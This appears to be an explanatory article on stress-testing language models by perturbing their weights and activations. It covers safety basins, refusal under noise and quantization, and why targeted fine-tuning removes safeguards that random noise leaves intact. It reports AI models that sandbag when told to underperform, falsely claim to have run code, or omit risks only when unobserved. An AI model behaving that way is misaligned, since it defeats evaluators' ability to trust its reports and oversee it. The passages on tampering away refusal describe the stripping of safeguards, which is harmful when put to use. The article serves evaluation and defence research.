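# Stress-testing trained models by perturbing their weights and activations

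## What is a perturbation test, and why use one?

A perturbation test changes a trained AI model and observes how its behaviour changes. Most tests of language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, vary only the prompts. In a perturbation test, the evaluator adds noise to the numbers inside the model, rounds those numbers, disturbs the model's internal signals or trains it a little further, and then runs the prompts again. Evaluators do this to find out how firmly training has fixed a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, and to look for abilities or knowledge that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

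### Weights, activations and the usual ways of changing them

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Inkling, a July 2026 model, has 975 billion of them, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Activations are the numbers a model computes inside its layers while it processes a particular input, so they change from one prompt to the next even though the weights stay the same.

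A toy example shows how noise in the weights reaches the output. A tiny model has to choose between "Sorry" and "Sure" as the first word of its reply to a harmful request. Its last layer receives two activations, 2 and 1, and has a weight matrix with one row for each word. The model multiplies each row by the activations and adds up the results, which gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.1 for "Sorry" and 0.6 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 for "Sure". It picks "Sorry", the word with the higher score. We then add a random number to each of the four weights, drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is called the noise scale and written σ. One possible draw is −0.12, 0.05, 0.08 and −0.03.

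| Version of the matrix | Row for "Sorry" | Row for "Sure" | Score of "Sorry" | Score of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.70 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| With noise | 0.68, 0.55 | 0.68, 0.67 | 1.91 | 2.03 |
| Rounded to the nearest 0.25 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The noisy model begins with "Sure". At this noise scale, about one draw in four flips the choice, so a single draw is weak evidence and evaluators repeat the test. The overall size of a change is its perturbation length, or L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is about 0.16 for the noise and 0.12 for the rounding. Noise of the same scale on the two activations would almost never flip this choice, because "Sorry" stays ahead as long as the first activation exceeds the second. The effect of a given σ can therefore depend heavily on where the noise is added.

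Developers routinely change weights for reasons other than testing. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each chosen weight matrix, adds the product of two small matrices to it, and trains only those two. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, two added matrices of width 16 hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Quantization saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits, which rounds each one to a nearby permitted value, as in the last row of the table. The full version of Inkling needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics processor memory, and the quantized version 600 gigabytes.

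Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, after which the model declines similar requests. Machine unlearning goes further and tries to remove chosen knowledge from the model while keeping the rest. The developer trains the model on a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. For example, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 1,600 passages from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 passages of encyclopedia text as the retain set. If the unlearned model then fails questions about the biology, the knowledge may be gone or only suppressed, and the failed answers look the same in both cases.

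### Why prompts are not enough

Prompt testing has a logical limit. Let h(x) stand for the harmfulness of a model's reply to prompt x. An evaluator who tries a set S of prompts, out of the set X of all possible prompts, learns the largest value of h within S, and

max of h over S ≤ max of h over X.

The worst behaviour found is therefore only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. Testing more prompts can raise the bound, but no feasible number will close the gap. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, which Che and colleagues point out is far more than the number of particles in the known universe.

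For example, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) saw no sign of this on their test prompts. Other researchers had found prompts that trigger it, but only through a large automated search. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of the habit, letting only a random fraction of the LoRA parameters change. With 5% free to change, the fabrication score reached 0.64 of the level that unrestricted LoRA training produced. The same limited training reached 0.00 for two behaviours that the prompt search had never found in Qwen, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. The limited training was enough to bring out a behaviour the model already had, but not to teach it a new one.

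A second reason to use perturbation tests is that users can modify open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can switch off any filter packaged with the model and fine-tune the model itself. People have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A prompt test of the original model therefore doesn't test the versions that the most worrying users will run. Safeguards can also be lost by accident, when a developer's harmless fine-tuning erodes refusal as a side effect. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts this as tampering, along with deliberate attacks, because its definition covers any modification of weights or internal representations that can undermine safeguards. Closed models face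 some of the same risk, since some providers sell fine-tuning as a service and thieves may copy weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a stolen model like an open one because fine-tuning can easily remove the safeguards of either.

Few developers have acted on this. Casper and colleagues found no report of tampering tests in the technical documents of most leading open-weight models, and knew of only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, that had gone through adversarial fine-tuning before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that assessing an open release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and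 cybersecurity. The trained model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model, which contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Thinking Machines Lab later tested versions of Inkling with refusal suppressed, and its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities among the grounds for release.

Che and colleagues borrow a third argument from safety engineering. Engineers design buildings to carry several times the load they expect, and by analogy a model should face stresses beyond those of normal use. But extra weight on a floor is more of the same kind of load, whereas noise in a model's weights is a different kind of stress from a clever prompt, so we need evidence that resistance to one goes with resistance to the other. For an open-weight model, fine-tuning by strangers hardly counts as an excess load because it is part of normal use.

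### Three questions, and what a change means for each

Evaluators perturb a model to test whether wanted behaviour survives, whether hidden behaviour appears, and whether removed knowledge returns. The purpose matters because the same result can be a bad sign in one test and useful evidence in another.

Suppose we add the same random noise to two hypothetical models. The first refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests before the noise and 40 afterwards. If it still writes fluently and answers ordinary questions, its safeguard was fragile. Real models often do better than this, and refusal holds throughout a "safety basin" around the original weights. The second model solves 30 of 100 mathematics problems before the noise and 60 afterwards. Random noise can hardly have added that much mathematical ability. Something in the original weights or instructions was holding the score down, and the noise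 disrupted it. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports rises of this kind in models instructed to underperform, or "sandbag".

When a perturbation brings back knowledge that a developer tried to remove, the removal may have failed, but this depends on the kind of perturbation. If an unlearned model regains its knowledge of biology after random noise or rounding, the knowledge was in the weights all along, whereas a model that regains it after fine-tuning on biology texts may have relearned the subject from them. Brief fine-tuning undoes most current unlearning, and much of the dispute is about how to interpret that.

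### The main doubt: a changed model is a different model

Prompt testing leaves the model unchanged, so its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts it. No perturbation test can match this, because a failure found after changing the weights belongs to the changed model, and the original may never fail that way on any prompt. On the other side, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what an auditor gains from access to weights and activations: stronger attacks, closer interpretation of the model's workings, and fine-tuning. The difference between the changed model and the original matters most when the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about the original. It matters much less when outsiders can modify the model, because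 the changed model is then itself a concern.

When a model shows a new behaviour after fine-tuning, it can be unclear whether the training surfaced a latent capability or imparted a new one, a distinction drawn in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). Training long enough on enough data will produce almost any behaviour in almost any model. There is also no agreed point at which to stop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that there will always be another way to raise a model's score, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

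Controls are the best answer so far. Kane and colleagues built five models that each misbehaved in one way, for instance by omitting obvious risks, but only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the replies. For each model they trained a twin without the misbehaviour. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the models from their twins. Limited fine-tuning distinguished them in all five pairs, because the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster. With too few trainable parameters neither model learned anything, and with too many both learned the behaviour and the difference disappeared. For most behaviours the gap was widest when 3–10% of the parameters could change, but for one, leaving a task half done, it was widest at 10–50%. The auditor also has to guess what to look for, because the method requires examples of the suspected behaviour. Kane and colleagues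 have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

Perturbing activations can put the model into a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre. This point is outside the disc, even though both original points were natural. They found such departures with three common methods of intervening on activations. Some are harmless because the change is in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Others can trigger computations that the model doesn't normally use and still produce the answer the experimenter expected.

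It is hard to measure how often that second, misleading case occurs, because nobody knows the true mechanism inside a real model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by planting hidden pathways in four models that were inactive on every benchmark prompt. The obvious check for false successes, measuring the distance between a disturbed activation and its nearest natural neighbour, did worse than chance on one of their two main tasks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units working outside their normal range, but the figure was about 30% for one restricted form of search on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. These results are reassuring for the older models, but no version of the check reliably catches a false pathway whose units each stay within their normal range.

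### Kinds of perturbation

Two choices define most perturbations: the place of the change, and the way the evaluator picks its direction.

| Direction | Change to the weights | Change to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Gaussian noise on each weight | Gaussian noise inside chosen layers |
| By search for the worst | The weight change that does most damage for a given perturbation length | An optimised disturbance that draws out harmful replies |
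| From training data | Full fine-tuning or LoRA, on harmful or harmless text | A steering vector: a fixed direction, computed from examples, that pushes the model towards or away from a behaviour |

A change to the weights affects every reply until someone reverses it, but a change to the activations lasts only as long as the evaluator keeps applying it. The lower two rows overlap, because fine-tuning on harmful examples is also a search for damaging changes, guided by data. Quantization and pruning (deleting weights) don't fit any of the rows, because they follow a fixed rule for each weight.

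Random noise is useful to experimenters because they can increase it gradually. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) used multiplicative noise, which changes larger weights by larger amounts, and justified the choice by its smooth dose-response curves. Pruning changes the model's architecture as well as disturbing it, and setting activations to zero tends to cause outright collapse, whereas noise causes gradual decline.

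### The measures

A perturbation can make a model look safe or dangerous just by damaging its general ability, so evaluators measure that ability alongside the behaviour they are testing. One such measure is MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 0.25. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options. Hossain and colleagues use MMLU-Pro to set a utility budget, counting a tampering attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its original score.

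WMDP-Bio has the same multiple-choice format and covers biology that could be used for harm as well as good. It is a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and a high score does not mean that a model could guide someone through a dangerous procedure. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct model scores 0.70 on WMDP-Bio and 0.64 on MMLU. Ideal unlearning would lower the WMDP-Bio score to 0.25 and leave the MMLU score unchanged.

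AdvBench and StrongREJECT are both used to measure compliance with harmful requests. AdvBench is a collection of about 500 harmful instructions, and results usually give the share that a model carries out or refuses. A crude count can include vague or useless answers as real help. StrongREJECT instead grades each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness, so a high score means a harmful reply. Some developers reverse the scale. Inkling's model card lists nine leading models at 98.0 to 99.8%, where high figures apparently mean safe replies, so the nine are almost indistinguishable on this measure. Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 different, mostly smaller open-weight models. Under the most effective attack within the utility budget, all of them scored above 0.74 on the original scale, where high scores mean harm.

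## How much random weight noise can a model's behaviour withstand?

Models trained to refuse harmful requests usually keep refusing when a little random noise is added to their weights. As the noise grows, they eventually stop refusing, and in many experiments the change is abrupt. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described this pattern in four open-weight chat models and called the safe region around a model's weights its "safety basin". Other researchers have since found similar basins for mathematics and programming, estimated their width, and tried to make them wider.

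### How to draw a safety landscape

A safety landscape is a graph of how often a model complies with harmful requests as its weights move away from their original values. Peng and colleagues draw it in four steps.

1. Draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution for every weight in the model. Together, these numbers form a direction, d.
2. Rescale the direction layer by layer, so that its length in each layer equals the length of that layer's own weights. If θᵢ stands for the weights of layer i and ‖ ‖ for length (the L2 norm), the rescaled direction is d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖.
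3. Move all the weights along this direction by a chosen amount α, from θ to θ + αd̂.
4. Give the changed model a fixed set of harmful requests and record the percentage that it doesn't refuse, known as the attack success rate. Then go back to step 3 with another α.

The landscape is the resulting function,

f(α) = S(θ + αd̂),

where S is the attack success rate, so a lower value means a safer model. The rescaling turns α into a proportion. At α = 0.1, every layer moves by 10% of its own length. Without this step, the same noise could swamp a layer of small weights while hardly disturbing a layer of large ones, and it would be hard to compare the landscapes of different models.

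The four-weight toy model that chooses between "Sorry" and "Sure" also has a landscape. Its weight matrix has a length of 1.32 and the noise we added had a length of 0.16, so that step was α ≈ 0.12. The results below are for other steps along the same line, with the two scores converted into probabilities in the usual way.

| α | Probability of "Sorry" | First word of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 62% | Sorry |
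| −0.05 | 58% | Sorry |
| 0 | 55% | Sorry |
| 0.05 | 52% | Sorry |
| 0.10 | 48% | Sure |
| 0.15 | 45% | Sure |

The first word flips at about α = 0.07. It never flips when α is negative, because the noise then makes "Sorry" more likely. Results from a single direction can therefore be lopsided, so experimenters sample several directions or plot a surface over two at once. In a model with 7 billion weights, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.00001.

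Peng and colleagues used 80 requests from AdvBench and 20 steps per direction. A program searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted every reply without one as a successful attack.

### Safety basins and the VISAGE score

The four models were chat versions of LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each, the attack success rate stayed near its original level for some distance around the original weights, then rose abruptly. The basins differed in depth and width. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, later formally defined the safety basin as the set of perturbations, up to a maximum size, for which S stays at or below a chosen threshold. They also argue that the basin is much narrower along the direction of harmful fine-tuning than along the direction of safety training, which they obtain by subtracting the unaligned model's weights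 from the aligned model's.

A model can leave the basin and still write fluently. When LLaMA2-7B-chat's weights were perturbed along one direction, the model at α = −0.25 solved a simple arithmetic problem and agreed, in fluent prose, to write a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = 0.25 it refused to write the tutorial but failed the arithmetic. At α = 0.5 and −0.5 it produced only disconnected words.

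The gibberish distorts the scoring, because a reply with no refusal phrase counts as compliance. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case after coarse quantization of Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.6 to 3,232, so it had practically lost the ability to write. Its attack success rate was 100% when scored by a search for refusal phrases, 0% by the classifier of HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and 72% by Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Peng and colleagues checked their basins with a second judge, but it was Llama Guard 2, the predecessor of the model that gave 72%. Failures in the outermost part of a landscape, where |α| is above about 0.4 and fluency breaks down, are therefore poor evidence of danger, and the failures that matter are those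 in fluent text at smaller |α|.

To compare models by a single number, Peng and colleagues average the landscape. Their VISAGE score (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation) is

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], with α drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5 and S < S_max.

E is the average, and S_max is the worst possible value of S, which is 100 when S is an attack success rate in per cent. A high score means a safe neighbourhood. The range stops at 0.5 because the models were completely broken beyond it. On LLaMA2, the average over three directions came close to the average over all eight that were tried, so the researchers used three from then on.

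The condition S < S_max can change the VISAGE score. Suppose that three sampled models have attack success rates of 0, 20 and 100. Read literally, the formula excludes the third model and gives (100 + 80) / 2 = 90, whereas averaging over all three gives 60. On the literal reading, a narrow basin can therefore score as well as a wide one. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and propose a separate measure of width as future work.

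| Model | Attack success rate, original weights | VISAGE, default system prompt | VISAGE, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | 0.38% | 90.40 (with LLaMA2's prompt) | 81.10 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 0.19% | 85.32 | 80.68 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.04 | 64.90 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.37 | 73.56 |

The four models are nearly indistinguishable on their original weights, but their VISAGE scores are further apart. The score also depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. An older Mistral, v0.1, fell from 74.11 to 20.78 when the researchers removed its system prompt. Some of the weights' apparent robustness therefore depends on the instructions, so a comparison between models has to hold those constant. Small differences in the score mean little, since the paper gives Vicuna-7B-v1.5 a score of 77.37 in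 one place and 73.26 in another.

Peng and colleagues propose using VISAGE to predict how well a model will withstand harmful fine-tuning, but the evidence for this is thin. They fine-tuned two models, LLaMA2 and Vicuna. After training on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2, which had the higher VISAGE score, complied with 85.2% of requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. This is the predicted order, but two models are too few to establish a correlation, and both had lost nearly all their refusal behaviour.

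Noise sometimes makes a model safer. Jailbreaks are prompts built to get past refusal, and some come from an automated search against one particular set of weights. Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreaks on LLaMA2. Four worked on the original model, but slightly perturbed versions resisted them better. Six prompts is a very small sample, but Vicuna showed the same sensitivity. Another version, Vicuna-7B-v1.3, was at a local peak of harmfulness when it had no system prompt, so small random changes to its weights made it refuse more often.

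Other researchers now use these landscapes to compare training methods. In *HarmRLVR* (2025), a model with an attack success rate of 2.5% and a wide basin lost almost the whole basin after harmful reinforcement learning, and complied at a high rate across the entire range of noise. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a VISAGE score of 56.1 for its method of restoring refusal after fine-tuning, the best of the methods it compares. Only the ranking within a paper is informative, because papers use different models and prompts, so this score can't be meaningfully compared with the default scores in the table above, which are all much higher.

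### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues believed that the basin shape was unique to safety. They had measured LLaMA2's accuracy on three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, American history and foreign policy) along one random direction, and found that it changed gradually, with no sudden drop. Accuracy on foreign policy was even slightly higher at α = 0.15 than with the original weights.

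Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a broader set of tests and reached a different conclusion in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, later revised and retitled *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They added Gaussian noise to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B and measured performance on MMLU, GSM8K's mathematics word problems, HumanEval's programming tasks, and refusal on AdvBench. Both the models' abilities and their refusal stayed nearly level up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed.

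Mistral had a smaller safety basin than Llama and Qwen, which fits the older Mistral's dependence on its system prompt in the VISAGE results. The same noise level can therefore leave one model's refusal intact and destroy another's, even when the two are about the same size.

According to Chen and colleagues, initial pretraining on general text creates a large basin for basic abilities such as language, and fine-tuning then creates smaller basins within it for safety, mathematics and coding. If this is right, increasing noise should usually destroy refusal before fluency, so over some range of noise levels a model would write well but rarely refuse. LLaMA2 behaved this way at α = −0.25.

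Larger models have wider basins, meaning that they tolerate more noise. Chen and colleagues found this in models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues had found it earlier when comparing the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2. One plausible reason is that independent errors partly cancel. Suppose refusal depends on a sum of equal contributions, each from a weight of 0.02 multiplied by an activation of 1. With 4 weights, the sum is 0.08, and noise with σ = 0.01 on each weight typically shifts it by 0.01 × √4 = 0.02, a quarter of its value. With 100 weights, the sum is 2 and the typical shift is 0.1, a twentieth of its value. Real networks are far less tidy than this, and size can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also saw the basin widen during pretraining, when the number of weights stays the same.

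### From a sample of directions to a guarantee

Chen and colleagues claim with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions in weight space leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusal intact at a noise scale of σ = 0.01. The claim is statistical because nobody can test every direction in a space with billions of dimensions.

A small example shows why such a claim is feasible. Suppose that we draw 44 random directions, perturb the model along each in turn, and find refusal intact every time. If only 90% of directions were safe, the chance of 44 successes in a row would be

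0.9^44 ≈ 0.0097,

or just under 1%. If fewer than 90% were safe, the chance would be smaller still. So 44 successes out of 44 would let us reject, with 99% confidence, the possibility that 90% of directions or fewer are safe. With 43 the chance would be 1.08%, which is slightly too high. The number of weights appears nowhere in the calculation. As in an opinion poll, the precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population.

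Chen and colleagues used a much larger sample of 100,000. They calculated the confidence limits with the Clopper-Pearson method, which is exact for outcomes that are either success or failure. Their version is two-sided, so it splits the 1% risk of error between an upper and a lower limit. An unbroken run of successes would then have to reach 51 to support the claim, since 0.9^51 is the first power of 0.9 below 0.005. In a sample of 100,000, about 90,250 successes would be enough, and an unbroken run would support the far stronger claim that more than 99.99% of directions are safe.

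The noise scale at which the guarantee holds is less clear. The headline figure is σ = 0.01, but an appendix goes only up to 0.003 for a strict form of the test, and a table gives 0.003 as the size of the basin. In a layer with a root-mean-square weight size of 0.02, noise at σ = 0.003 moves the layer by 15% of its length. Noise at σ = 0.01 moves it by 50%, the distance beyond which Peng and colleagues found their models completely broken. The smaller figure is safer to rely on until someone reconciles the two.

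Even at its strongest, the guarantee allows almost one in ten random directions to break refusal. It covers only the prompts tested and only directions drawn at random. An attacker who fine-tunes a model does not move its weights in a random direction, so the guarantee does not cover that case.

### Is the floor of the basin really flat?

The shape of the toy model's landscape depends on which column of the table we plot. The first word stays "Sorry" as α goes from −0.10 to 0.05, then switches abruptly to "Sure". The probability of "Sorry" declines steadily across the whole range, including at the point where the word switches. The behaviour can change abruptly even when the underlying probability changes smoothly, because the model must output one word or the other.

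Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in real models. The landscape has a flat floor when they mark a model's generated answers right or wrong, but it is smooth, with no such floor, when they score the likelihood the model assigns to the correct text. The flatness may therefore be partly a threshold effect, in which noise weakens the model's preference for the right answer from the start but the benchmark score doesn't change until that preference reverses.

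They reply that the wording of the answers changes inside the basin while the refusal or the solution holds. This answers the version of the objection in which the noise is too weak to affect the text. But a threshold effect is still possible, because a model can rephrase its refusal while getting steadily closer to complying.

The better measure depends on the use. A person who sends a harmful request receives either a refusal or help, so the flat floor reflects how the model actually behaves. An evaluator who wants to know how close a model's refusals are to failing would learn more from likelihoods, which shift before any refusal fails.

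The average over many prompts can also change more gradually than the result on each one. If each request has its own tipping point, the overall refusal rate drops sharply only if those points are close together; otherwise it declines gradually. Liu and colleagues found a gradual decline when they added Gaussian noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on requests from HarmBench. The last three columns give the attack success rate according to three judges.

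| Noise level | Perplexity | Average accuracy on 11 ability tests | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

These results show no flat stretch at the noise levels tested, perhaps partly because the unperturbed model already complied with about a tenth of the requests and was probably close to complying with others. The models in the VISAGE comparison, by contrast, refused nearly everything on AdvBench. A flat region may also exist below σ = 1. The paper doesn't define the unit of σ, which can't be the plain standard deviation because noise of that size would be far larger than the weights, which are typically a few hundredths. These levels therefore can't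 be compared with Chen and colleagues' 0.01.

How fragile the model looks depends on the judge. At σ = 2, the attack success rate more than doubled when measured by searching for refusal phrases, and rose by about half when measured by the HarmBench classifier. Some of the replies that no longer contain a refusal are presumably too muddled to count as help. The difference is clearer for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, where the same noise raised the rate from 33.3% to 39.9% by refusal phrases and from 30.7% to 39.0% by Llama Guard 3, but lowered it from 29.7% to 24.9% by the HarmBench classifier.

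Any judgement of fragility also has to account for the loss of general ability. At σ = 2, Llama's average accuracy is 11.6% below its original value. A 10% limit on lost utility, which Hossain and colleagues apply to MMLU-Pro scores, would exclude that model but admit the one at σ = 1.5, whose attack success rate is 5 to 8 percentage points above the original. On these figures, the model is fragile in the sense that it gets steadily worse under noise, but its refusal does not collapse.

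### Training with noise to widen the basin

If noise reveals a narrow basin, a developer can try to widen it by adding noise during training. Ordinary training minimises the loss L(θ), a measure of the model's errors, at a single set of weights. Chen and colleagues' GO optimizer instead minimises the average loss over noisy copies,

E[L(θ + ε)], where ε is Gaussian noise,

so it favours weights whose neighbours also perform well. They tried it on a version of GPT-2 with 127 million parameters and obtained a wider basin than ordinary training gave. They also derive a bound that links the width of the basin to the harm that deliberate weight changes can do, which would make a wide basin valuable for more than resisting random noise. But the experiment concerned the pretraining of a language model thousands of times smaller than Inkling. It leaves open whether the method would protect refusal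 in a full-size chat model, or what it would cost there.

In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) wanted networks that could run on low-power analogue chips, where physical errors constantly disturb the weights. They trained classifiers to sort pictures into 100 categories, with different amounts of noise in the weights, and then tested them under noise. At the strongest test noise, 0.07 on their scale, a classifier trained without noise got 47.1% of the pictures right. Training with the same noise as in the test raised this to 59.4%, and training with slightly more, 0.08, raised it to 61.4%. This lowered accuracy in the absence of noise from 79.3% to 77.1%. At every level of test noise they tried, the best training noise was higher than the test noise.

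Liu and colleagues apply a related idea to refusal, after the main training is over. They first give the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, which computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Then they add ten steps of a gradient-free method called zeroth-order optimization. Each of these steps draws a random direction v, measures the loss f with a little of v added to the weights and with the same amount subtracted, and estimates

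g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β × v,

where β sets the size of the trial noise. The weights then move a short way against g. If the loss is 0.50 on the plus side and 0.54 on the minus side, the model moves towards the plus side. Because the method compares noisy copies of the model, it tends to reduce the average loss in the neighbourhood, much as the GO optimizer does.

In the full version, Liu and colleagues change only the layers where noise and quantization harm safety most, which they find by testing one layer at a time. The ten steps lengthen training by about 13% and need a third of the memory of the first stage.

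Most of the improvement comes from the first stage, ordinary safety training. At σ = 2, it cut Llama's attack success rate from 16.7% to 12.0% as measured by the HarmBench classifier, and from 22.3% to 10.7% as measured by Llama Guard 3. The gradient-free steps on selected layers lowered these rates to 10.7% and 9.7%, but the rate measured by refusal phrases rose slightly, from 14.7% to 15.6%. Applying the steps to all layers changed none of the three figures. The gains were larger under coarse quantization, where the Llama Guard 3 rate fell from 25.0% to 17.7% with selected layers.

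On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, safety training lowered the Llama Guard 3 rate to 9.3% without noise, but at σ = 2 it was back up to 25.2%. Gradient-free steps on all layers lowered that only to 24.9%. The small effect is unsurprising, because ten steps can explore only a few random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions. The trial noise, whose scale β was at most 0.003, may also have been too weak. Jacobson and colleagues' classifiers did best when the training noise exceeded the test noise, but without a unit for σ it is unclear which was larger here.

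## Why do small deliberate weight changes break what random noise leaves intact?

A small deliberate change to a model's weights can stop it from refusing, even if it still refuses after a much larger random change. Random noise changes billions of weights independently, so very little of it points in any particular direction. Fine-tuning coordinates the changes, so it can move the weights directly towards those of a model that no longer refuses.

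### Length and direction

Noise of scale σ on n weights has a typical length of σ√n. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so at σ = 0.003 the length is

0.003 × √7,600,000,000 ≈ 262.

If we choose a direction u of length 1 before drawing the noise ε, the noise moves the model along u by ε₁u₁ + ε₂u₂ + …, a sum with standard deviation σ × √(u₁² + u₂² + …) = σ. The typical movement along u is only 0.003, however many weights the model has. If moving along u destroys refusal, noise of length 262 hardly tests that direction.

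The toy model that chooses between "Sorry" and "Sure" shows how much the number of weights matters. "Sorry" leads by 0.2, and the lead shrinks fastest when the four weights change in the proportions −2, −1, 2 and 1. A step of length 0.063 in that direction removes the lead. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.2 and a typical component of 0.1 along that direction, so about one draw in four flips the answer. Suppose we add billions of weights that have no influence on the choice, until the model is as large as Qwen. The noise grows to a length of about 8,700, but its typical component along that direction is still 0.1, so it still flips about one draw in four. The deliberate step is still 0.063 long, about 140,000 times shorter than the noise.

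Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove a general version. They use the Fisher information matrix, F, which measures how sharply a model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction of weight space. For a small random step, the expected damage to a trained behaviour is approximately

½σ² × Tr(F),

where Tr(F), the trace, is the total sensitivity over all perpendicular directions. A deliberate step of length D along the most sensitive direction instead does damage of ½D²λ, where λ is the sensitivity of that direction alone.

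Suppose two models have 1,000 weights each. One has a sensitivity of 1 in every direction, while the other has a sensitivity of 1,000 in a single direction and none elsewhere. Noise with σ = 0.01 does the same average damage to both, 0.05. A deliberate step of length 0.01 does damage of 0.00005 to the even model and 0.05 to the concentrated one. The two models therefore have the same average result on a noise test, although one is a thousand times more vulnerable to a deliberate change. The formula also suggests why safety basins end. Strong enough noise does harm because its small effects add up over a great many directions, even though it doesn't move the weights far in any of them.

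Random noise can still produce a particular behaviour if a wide enough region of weight space gives rise to it. Gan and Isola, in *Neural Thickets* (2026), sampled many random perturbations of large pretrained models, kept those that did best on a task and combined their answers by voting. The results were competitive with standard training methods. In small models, such improvements were too rare to find by chance. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on GSM8K's mathematics problems, keeping the best 20 of 300 perturbations and retesting them on new problems. Improvements persisted in 12 of 18 models, and on average 20% of the selected perturbations still helped.

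Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, doubt that the noise finds better models. They left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the scores that the model gives each possible next token. On most reasoning tasks this worked at least as well as perturbing all the weights, so the gains may come from generating varied answers and choosing among them. Under either explanation, much of the gain comes from selection, which an evaluator who averages refusal rates over a few random draws does not do.

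### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

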